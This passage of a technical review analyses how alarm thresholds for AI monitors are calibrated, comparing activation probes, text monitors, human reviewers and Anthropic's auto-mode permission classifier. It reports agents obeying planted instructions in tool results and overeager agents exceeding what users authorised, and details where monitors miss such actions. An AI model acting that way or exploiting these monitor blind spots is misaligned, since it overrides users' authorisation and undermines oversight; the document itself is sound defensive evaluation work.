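When researchers read recall off the test set's own ROC curve, the false-positive rate comes out right by construction, because the same negatives both set the threshold and measure the rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) evaluates its detector on held-out data like this, and states that it involved no separate calibration step. It does prove what such a step would guarantee. With m separate safe examples and confidence 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate exceeds the intended one by at most

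√(log(2/δ) / (2m))

This margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence. The order-statistic rule is much tighter, since it can certify a budget of 1 per cent from the same sample.

If researchers set the threshold before the test, they then have to measure the false-positive rate. The nominal rate is the one they meant the threshold to produce, and the realised rate is the share of fresh negatives that the monitor flags. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports both for a detector of hidden marks in agents' output. Over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 cases, with a nominal rate of 5 per cent, the realised rate ranged from 2.4 to 8.6 per cent and averaged 4.8. Recall averaged 78 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the threshold came from 200 negatives each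 time, sampling error alone would explain nearly all the variation in the false-positive rate.

A larger calibration set narrows the range of realised false-alarm rates. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested probes that warn when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They set thresholds on more than 3,000 healthy responses for each of three models. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the realised rates on new prompts from the same sources were between 4.5 and 5.6 per cent.

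Reading recall off the test curve is still a good way to compare monitors, because it measures them at exactly the same false-positive rate. When thresholds are fixed in advance, two monitors usually have different false-positive rates on the test data, so a reader needs each monitor's false-positive rate and recall to compare them.

### Four settings and three kinds of monitor

Gao fixed thresholds in advance for monitors that read a model's activations, in four settings.

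| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Calibration negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | One attack case, with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent's task will fail | One type of request | 23 |

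Only the AgentDojo monitor clearly predicts misbehaviour by an agent, but setting a threshold raises the same statistical problems for the other targets. In LASR, the probe reads the activations of Llama-3.2-3B before the model starts its reply. In AgentDojo, it reads those of Qwen2.5-7B just after the agent receives a tool result with a planted instruction, and before the agent acts on it. In ST-WebAgentBench, where the agent uses customer-management software through a browser, the probe gives a score before each action.

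Gao compared three monitors in each setting. The text monitor uses only what an outsider could read, such as word counts and, in every setting but Models Under Pressure, forecasts from a larger language model. The activation monitor is a probe, and the joint monitor combines the two. Gao set thresholds for false-positive budgets of 5 and 10 per cent, using the order-statistic rule at 95 per cent confidence, then ran the monitors on the test set without further changes. No monitor met the passing standard, which was to catch at least 80 per cent of positives at both budgets and keep the realised false-positive rate within each budget.

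| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False-positive rate, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
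| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5 per cent budget. Its AUROC was calculated over individual attempts, whereas each case includes up to ten attempts. The other AgentDojo monitors, whose AUROCs were calculated over cases, reached only about 0.8.

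Adding activations to the text monitor helped in some settings. In LASR, the joint monitor caught more refusals than the text monitor at both budgets and raised fewer false alarms. The same was true in Models Under Pressure at the 10 per cent budget. On AgentDojo, adding activations didn't improve recall at either budget.

Monitors failed Gao's test for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

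| Cause | How it shows | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few negatives | The calibration rule finds no threshold, or only a very strict one | More independent legitimate cases |
| Overlapping scores | Recall is low even at a threshold that uses the whole budget | A better monitor |
| A calibration set unlike the test set | The realised false-positive rate differs from the expected one by more than chance allows | Calibration data from the traffic that the monitor will watch |

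### Too few negatives

In ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 negatives were too few for either budget, so the monitor abstained. The test set alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but counting steps would not have helped because steps of the same type of request are not independent.

A shortage of negatives also explains part of the low recall in Models Under Pressure. With 69 negatives, the rule sets the threshold for a 5 per cent false-positive budget at the highest score in the sample, which gives an average false-positive rate of only about 1.4 per cent. The joint monitor's actual rate was 0.7 per cent. At the looser threshold meant for 10 per cent, the same monitor caught 74.2 per cent of positives with a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, so a researcher reading the test curve at a 5 per cent false-positive rate would have reported recall of at least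 74 per cent instead of 64 per cent. The gap of ten points or more comes from setting a safe threshold with so few examples.

Ignoring a shortage of calibration data can push the false-positive rate above its target. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text in training data. One version took its threshold from the scores of the 15 documents used to fit the detector. Its target false-positive rate was 5 per cent, but it flagged 21 per cent of new human-written documents in three fields. If the threshold had been the second-highest score from 15 documents not used for fitting, it would have flagged only about 12 per cent on average, so part of the excess probably came from reusing the fitting data. Thresholds from a separate pool of 100 documents kept the rate close to 5 per cent.

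### Overlapping scores

LASR had 372 calibration negatives, enough to set a useful threshold at either budget. Gao also tested the activation monitor with thresholds that omit the confidence margin and so use more of the budget. At a nominal 10 per cent, recall rose from 77.8 to 81.3 per cent, but the actual false-positive rate was 11.4 per cent. At a nominal 5 per cent, recall was still only 74.8 per cent. The margin therefore partly explains the near miss at 10 per cent, but at 5 per cent recall fell short mainly because many positives scored no higher than the most suspicious negatives. Moving more of the existing data into the calibration set did not solve the problem either.

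Training can sometimes reduce the overlap where it matters. In the partial-AUROC experiment with the LASR probe, described under ranking metrics, recall at the 10 per cent budget rose although AUROC fell, and the realised false-positive rate dropped from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. The repeat at 5 per cent failed, so the experiment shows that recall at a fixed budget and AUROC can move in opposite directions, but it does not show that this kind of training works reliably.

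Overlap is harder to judge on AgentDojo. The monitor with average activations caught none of the 38 positives at its 5 per cent threshold and four at its 10 per cent threshold. Neither threshold raised a false alarm among the 75 negatives, so both were stricter than the test set required, and a lower one would probably have caught more within the allowed false-positive rate. The result shows what an operator would have got from Gao's procedure, but not the most the monitor could have caught at a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

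### A calibration set unlike the test set

On AgentDojo, the 10 per cent threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, it would flag about 4 of the 75 test negatives on average. The last-token activation monitor flagged 14, or 18.7 per cent. Gao calculates that this would happen by chance less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The text and joint monitors flagged 15 each. The text monitor reads no activations, so the mismatch between calibration and test cases was not limited to activations.

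A guarantee about future false alarms therefore depends on future sessions resembling the calibration set. Gao's calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, and the audit does not identify which difference between them mattered.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports a larger failure after deliberately changing the request templates and source formats. Its calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from two models, Luna and Sol, in the calibration set. With the new templates and formats, it flagged 7.8 per cent of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.9 per cent of Sol's. The stricter threshold had also cut recall on Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Because the templates and formats changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

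New calibration data can often correct a monitor's false-positive rate, but not its recall. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests language models that look for errors in clinical notes written by AI. One judge scored notes out of 10 and flagged anything below full marks. Between 90 and 98 per cent of clean notes in the prepared sets got full marks, but the judge flagged 44.2 per cent of real notes without known errors. Flagging only scores below 8 reduced this to 5.2 per cent, but the judge then caught 32.2 per cent of the notes with errors. It still did better than a rival judge, as it had on the prepared sets.

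A mismatch can also make a monitor too reluctant to raise alarms. When De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on two sources they had kept out of training and calibration, the realised false-positive rates fell below 1 per cent at a nominal 5 per cent. For two of the three models, the plain probes still raised an alarm on almost every repetitive response, but the alarm came before the repetition began in only 20 and 12 per cent of these responses, compared with 59 and 26 per cent on familiar sources. An operator who checked only that the false-positive rate stayed below 5 per cent would not have noticed the drop in early alarms.

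### How much weight the audit can bear

The AgentDojo test had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the audit labels the result as insufficiently supported. With so few cases, a monitor that detected none of them could still have a true recall of up to about 9 per cent. At the 5 per cent budget, every hijack that the three main monitors caught came from one environment, a simulated Slack workspace. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from there, so its false-positive rate was 14.3 per cent in Slack but 2.7 per cent overall.

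The ten-attempt unit is unusual. It suits a system that retries the same task and where every false alarm along the way does some harm, but not an agent that tries once or a monitor that stops everything at its first alarm. Gao recalculated the rates for fewer attempts, with new thresholds for each number of attempts.

| Attempts per case | Negative cases | Positive cases | Text: false-positive rate | Text: recall | Joint: false-positive rate | Joint: recall |
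|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 14 | 8.8% | 64.3% | 11.8% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 31 | 12.7% | 74.2% | 10.9% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 66 | 33 | 12.1% | 66.7% | 10.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 75 | 38 | 20.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

These figures are for the 10 per cent budget. The realised false-positive rate is far above budget only with ten attempts, so the evidence of a mismatch depends partly on the choice of unit. The results for one attempt also depend on which attempt is used. When Gao used each of the ten alone, the joint monitor's recall ranged from 0 to 95.7 per cent.

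Gao planned the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests before collecting the results, but both rely on one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The AgentDojo test covers one type of attack in four environments, and the ST-WebAgentBench test covers one application. Gao analysed the other two settings after seeing earlier results on them. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the original training data, but removing them lowered the joint monitor's recall at the 5 per cent budget only from 71.9 to 70.7 per cent. Gao chose the required recall of 80 per cent, and an operator for whom misses do little harm could accept less. The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC is not enough to justify an alarm threshold, but it does not show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

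### When the first alert comes

Two monitors with the same recall and false-positive rate can differ in how much time they leave to intervene. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to read an agent's steps as they happen and warn that the run will fail. They trained some monitors to predict failure within three steps of the end and others to predict it at any distance.

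They used the highest score from each successful calibration run to set thresholds for a nominal false-positive rate of 10 per cent of successful runs. This method controls the rate only on average over possible calibration sets. An alert counts if it comes before the last step. They measured lead as the share of the run remaining at the first alert and averaged it over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero.

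| Benchmark | Target | Average precision | Realised false-positive rate | Recall | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (browsing) | Within 3 steps | 0.836 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena (browsing) | Any distance | 0.953 | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | Within 3 steps | 0.699 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | Any distance | 0.855 | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
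| SkillsBench (coding) | Within 3 steps | 0.591 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | Any distance | 0.967 | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Within 3 steps | 0.556 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Any distance | 0.963 | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

Among the monitors trained on the last three steps, the one for WebArena has the highest average precision but the lowest recall and the shortest lead. Its higher average precision is partly due to the base rate, since about 30 per cent of the scored points in WebArena are positives, compared with 7 to 9 per cent in the other benchmarks. The TerminalBench monitor has the lowest average precision of the four, but it catches nearly all failures and raises the alarm with over a fifth of the run remaining.

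Training a monitor to predict failure at any distance produces much earlier alerts. On tau2-bench the lead rises from 16.5 to 55.3 per cent of the run, while recall falls from 99.7 to 87.8 per cent. An operator who can still rescue a failing run halfway through might prefer the earlier monitor even though it misses more failures. High recall can be of little use to that operator if the alerts come late. A simple anomaly detector that Huang and colleagues used for comparison caught every failure on three benchmarks, but its lead was only 4 to 8 per cent.

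On tau2-bench, all 18 trained monitors (six targets, each trained three times) had a realised false-positive rate above the nominal 10 per cent. One unlucky split of the data could explain this without a systematic mismatch, because the monitors share the same calibration and test runs. With 718 successful runs in each set, sampling error alone gives the realised rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The average rates for the six targets ranged from 10.8 to 13.1 per cent, at most about two standard deviations above the nominal rate.

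Huang and colleagues measure lead back from the end of the run, so an alert with a long lead can still come too late. If an agent leaks a password at step 10 of 40 and the monitor alerts at step 20, the lead is 50 per cent even though the alert came 10 steps after the leak. De Negri and colleagues avoid this problem by marking where each failure begins. One rule they test raises an alarm only when a response reaches its length limit. On the model Apertus, this rule has an AUROC of 0.999, because repetitive responses nearly always run to the limit and healthy ones seldom do, but its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the repetition starts. The median alarm from a probe with almost the same AUROC comes 172 tokens before the repetition starts.

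AUROC was also a poor guide to choosing among 27 ways of training the Apertus probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked the resulting probes on validation data, once by AUROC and once by how much of the text just before the repetition each probe flagged. They then compared both rankings with a ranking by the second measure on the test data. The AUROC ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the test ranking, while the other had a correlation of 0.94. To use such a measure for agents, researchers would have to label the step at which misbehaviour begins as well as whether it occurred.

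## Experiments with human reviewers

The case for a low limit on false positives rests partly on assumptions about people, such as Axelsson's assumption about how many false alerts a security officer would tolerate. If reviewers read a thousand alerts as carefully as a hundred, a company that can afford the reviews has less reason to limit them. Researchers have since tested some of these assumptions, and one study compares people directly with a monitor.

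### The study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command or leave the decision to the auto mode classifier. To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026. The testers did coding tasks in a practice environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

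The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

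The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they mostly caught commands that the classifier would have caught anyway. Having these testers check everything the classifier allowed would have raised recall from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but those who got that far may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group.

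Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to show this, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan also gives a user more to disagree with than a single command does.

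### What a fair comparison would need

The study reports no false-positive rate for either side, so neither recall figure can be compared with random flagging.

Other figures suggest that the classifier would still outperform the testers if both blocked harmless commands at the same rate. If the testers rejected 3 per cent of harmless requests, as Claude Code users do, then by the weighted-coin method the classifier would have to block about 20 per cent of harmless commands to be no better than them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, gives Anthropic's published false-positive rate for the system as 0.4 per cent. That rate comes from different traffic and the 3 per cent from different people, so the size of the classifier's lead at equal rates is unknown.

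A fair comparison would count the harmless requests that testers rejected, run the classifier on those same requests, and compare recall at the testers' false-positive rate. Counting the rejections might need no new sessions, since the testers must have already answered thousands of ordinary requests. The harmless requests should also include some that look dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests automatic approval of agents' commands, pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Approvers that relied on text blocked both. A person who sees only the command would have the same difficulty.

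An outside team should choose the dangerous commands, because Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default, and its classifier was probably built to stop the commands the company considers clearly dangerous. The team should also publish how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 sessions shared only 20 commands, the classifier's 89 per cent would be based on something closer to 20 independent decisions.

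The testers were also not working on their own projects, and had little to lose if a command wiped a practice environment. Developers with real code at stake might look harder, but a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives some reason for doubt (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). In the survey, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and the actions they approved without close review were not necessarily harmful. Still, the results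 do not suggest that people become careful when the project is their own.

Reviewers would miss some problems even if they paid more attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants who oversaw agents' work ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found most of them.

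### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare objects. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when 50 per cent of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

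The same thing seems to happen to professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings also differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they believe that the patients are real.

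*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, and their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things, which a ROC curve describes for a monitor, did not reliably change.

The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported bigger effects, a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. People who review an agent's commands seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

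Researchers are still studying why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, a reviewer's misses depend on boredom as well as on what the reviewer expects to find.

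Few of these experiments used targets as rare as misbehaviour by agents may be. One exception is a study of a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research article, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. These frequencies are for individual items, and players saw other illegal items much more often. This suggests that a reviewer could miss an unusual kind of misbehaviour even in a queue with plenty of the common kinds.

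### Analysts who face mostly false alerts

For a reviewer who reads only a monitor's alerts, the share of bad sessions in the queue is the monitor's precision, not the base rate across all sessions. At the company with 100,000 daily sessions, that share is 1.6 per cent at the looser threshold and 10.7 per cent at the stricter one, so the choice of threshold also affects how rare misbehaviour looks to the reviewer.

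*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) varied the share of alarms that were false. Participants recruited at a university judged 50 simulated alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Of these participants, 51 provided usable data. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other.

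| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of true alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took longer and had much lower precision, but the difference in true alarms escalated was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not clearly support the idea that false alarms make people miss attacks, at least over a 20-minute task. With only seven true alarms in the second queue, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

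The fall in precision is also weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. The published averages imply that the first group escalated about 28 per cent of false alarms and the second about 23 per cent. If the second group had escalated true and false alarms at the same rates as the first, its precision would still have been only about 31 per cent, because its queue contained so few true alarms. The drop comes from this low base rate, which lowers monitors' precision in the same way. The second group was, if anything, slightly more reluctant to escalate.

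The article contrasts this result with a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people missed a larger share of malicious emails only when 99 per cent of all the emails were harmless. Together, the experiments suggest that reviewers may cope with a precision of 10 or 15 per cent but start to miss more at around 1 per cent. Two experiments with different tasks are too few to establish the precision at which this change occurs.

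In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the false alarms were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the rule works as designed but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking such alarms is tedious and can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. But they did not measure how many attacks analysts missed, and they cite an earlier interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

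Analysts can do well on individual alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83 per cent of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. They knew that a researcher was waiting for an explanation, which may have made them concentrate harder, so the figure is probably closer to analysts' best performance than to their performance late in a long shift.

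### The recall of monitor and reviewer together

If a person has to confirm an alert before anything happens, misbehaviour is stopped only when the monitor flags it and the reviewer recognises it:

combined recall = monitor's recall × reviewer's recall on the sessions it flags

The company's looser threshold flags 16 of the 20 bad sessions a day, and the stricter one flags 12. If reviewers open every alert and recognise low-scoring bad sessions as easily as high-scoring ones, the looser threshold stops more misbehaviour only if reviewers' recall at that threshold is more than 75 per cent (12/16) of their recall at the stricter one. The table below uses the size of the drop found in the studies above.

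| Source of the drop | Reviewer's recall, stricter | Reviewer's recall, looser | Stopped a day, stricter | Stopped a day, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 85% | 85% | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Evans and colleagues | 88% | 70% | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 93% | 70% | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Anthropic's testers | 17% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The two rows on visual search probably exaggerate the drop, because targets in those studies went from half of all cases to about 1 in 100, a much larger change than from 10.7 to 1.6 per cent. Rarity alone might therefore still leave the looser threshold slightly better than the stricter one. The people in the last row were approving commands in the middle of other work, and their catch rate fell as they saw more requests. An analyst whose job is to investigate alerts would surely do better than 5 per cent.

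Workload could still make the stricter threshold the better choice. The looser one raises nine times as many alerts, so the same staff would have about one minute for each instead of ten, and their recall could easily fall by more than a quarter. The four extra bad sessions also have lower scores and may be harder to recognise. A company that hires 21 reviewers might gain from the looser threshold, but one that keeps its three would probably catch fewer bad sessions with it.

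The product rule also applies when a monitor blocks a command but lets the user override the block. In Anthropic's study, the classifier and the tester both rejected 137 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers had been able to override the classifier's blocks and had made the same decisions, the combined recall would have been 13 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier alone. A warning from the classifier would probably have made testers more careful and raised the combined recall, but the study did not test that arrangement.

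Ranking alerts can help reviewers focus on those most likely to be real. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that the best risk-scoring methods for security alerts averaged an AUROC of 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. AUROC doesn't measure whether analysts notice more attacks when alerts are ranked this way.

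A company can measure its reviewers' recall by adding known bad sessions to the queue. Evans and colleagues did something similar with mammograms and suggest doing it routinely. Adding ten sessions a day would give 200 test cases in 20 working days, enough to estimate recall to within about six percentage points. Reviewing them would take 100 minutes a day. At the stricter threshold, the added sessions would also raise the share of bad sessions in the queue from 11 to 18 per cent. That might make reviewers a little more alert, though *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have had limited success.

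## Error rates of a permission classifier in use

The classifier in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is part of auto mode. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the feature's launch on 24 March 2026. Anthropic published error rates for the launch version, some of them measured on its employees' real work. An independent test in April found a miss rate nearly five times as high as Anthropic's.

### A strict filter and a second look

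Many tool calls never reach the classifier. These include calls to read-only tools, such as file search, and edits to files inside the project directory, which are exempt because a user can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

It works in two stages. Both use the same model (Sonnet 4.6 at launch) and the same input, apart from the final instruction. Stage one answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it clears a call, the call runs. If it flags the call, stage two reasons about it before deciding, and only a second flag blocks it. Anthropic gives these error rates:

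| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The synthetic leaks are generated attempts to send private data outside the company, many of them disguised.

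Stage two can cancel alerts but can't add any, so it can only lower the false-positive rate and recall. Both rates follow the product rule from the previous section:

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

where stage two's rates are the shares of harmless and dangerous calls that it flags among those already flagged by stage one. Stage one flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real calls and stage two upheld about 40 of those flags, or 4.7 per cent. Of the dangerous actions that reached it, stage two upheld about 89 per cent of the overeager ones and 96 per cent of the leaks. This is much better than discarding stage one's alerts at random, which would have cut recall on overeager actions to about 4 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

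Multiplying the error rates from separate tests of the two stages doesn't reliably give the error rate of the pair. Suppose stage two, run alone on all traffic, flagged 1 per cent of harmless calls. If the stages made unrelated errors, the pair would flag 0.085 per cent. If stage one also flagged every harmless call that stage two flagged, the pair would flag the full 1 per cent. Two stages that run the same model on almost the same text probably share many errors.

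The two stages together can't have higher recall than stage one, because a dangerous call that stage one clears never reaches stage two. That is a good reason to make stage one strict, since its false alarms only add some computing. If a reasoned decision takes 20 times as much compute as a quick one and 8.5 per cent of calls need both, the average call takes as much compute as 2.7 quick decisions, compared with 20 for reasoning about every call.

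### Precision when 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous

Anthropic has not published how often its agents attempt dangerous actions. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 calls contain 100 dangerous ones. At the error rates for overeager actions, stage one flags 93 of these and about 8,490 harmless calls, so its precision, the share of flagged calls that are dangerous, is 1.1 per cent. After both stages, 83 dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones remain blocked, which raises precision to 17 per cent.

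| Base rate | Precision, stage one | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If 1 in 1,000 calls is dangerous, adding stage two lets about 10 more dangerous calls through and prevents about 8,090 false blocks, or nearly 780 for each extra miss. Blocking on stage one's verdict alone would make sense only if a miss did at least 780 times as much harm as a false block, which might be true for some actions. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier is designed never to approve.

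The false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent comes from a fairly large sample. Forty false blocks in 10,000 independent calls would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, but calls from the same session or employee are not independent. Two questions about the sample also remain open.

Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a collection of 4,000 real tool calls from sessions in which developers had switched off permission checks. Under auto mode's rules, only 2,110 of these would go to a reviewer. If Anthropic's sample had a similar mix and included every call, an overall rate of 0.4 per cent would correspond to about 0.8 per cent among the calls that the classifier checked.

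It is also unclear whether anyone removed dangerous calls hidden among the 10,000 in the sample. If there were 10 and the classifier blocked 8, the actual false-positive rate would be about 0.3 per cent and precision about 20 per cent.

### The 52 overeager actions

The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. It is based on 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 6.6 per cent miss rate after stage one doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8 per cent and 4 would be 7.7 per cent. Averaging over several runs of the classifier would explain this, but Anthropic does not mention doing so.

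Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier is also more likely to miss these, the test overstates its recall. Suppose half of all overeager actions are obvious and half are subtle, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 50 per cent of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 70 per cent, but its measured recall would be 82 per cent on a test set in which 80 per cent of the cases are obvious.

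Anthropic also used this test set while designing the classifier. It tuned stage one for higher recall than stage two on these cases, and it gave the results on them as part of its reason for hiding the agent's own prose from the classifier. Because the design was chosen for doing well on these 52 cases, it will probably do a little worse on new ones. The 1,000 generated leaks give a narrower interval, about 4 to 7 per cent, but they may share templates, and they represent only one kind of harm.

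In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

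### Retrying after a block

A false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent would be a nuisance in long sessions if every block stopped the agent until a person responded. A session with 200 independent, harmless calls to the classifier would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one stop.

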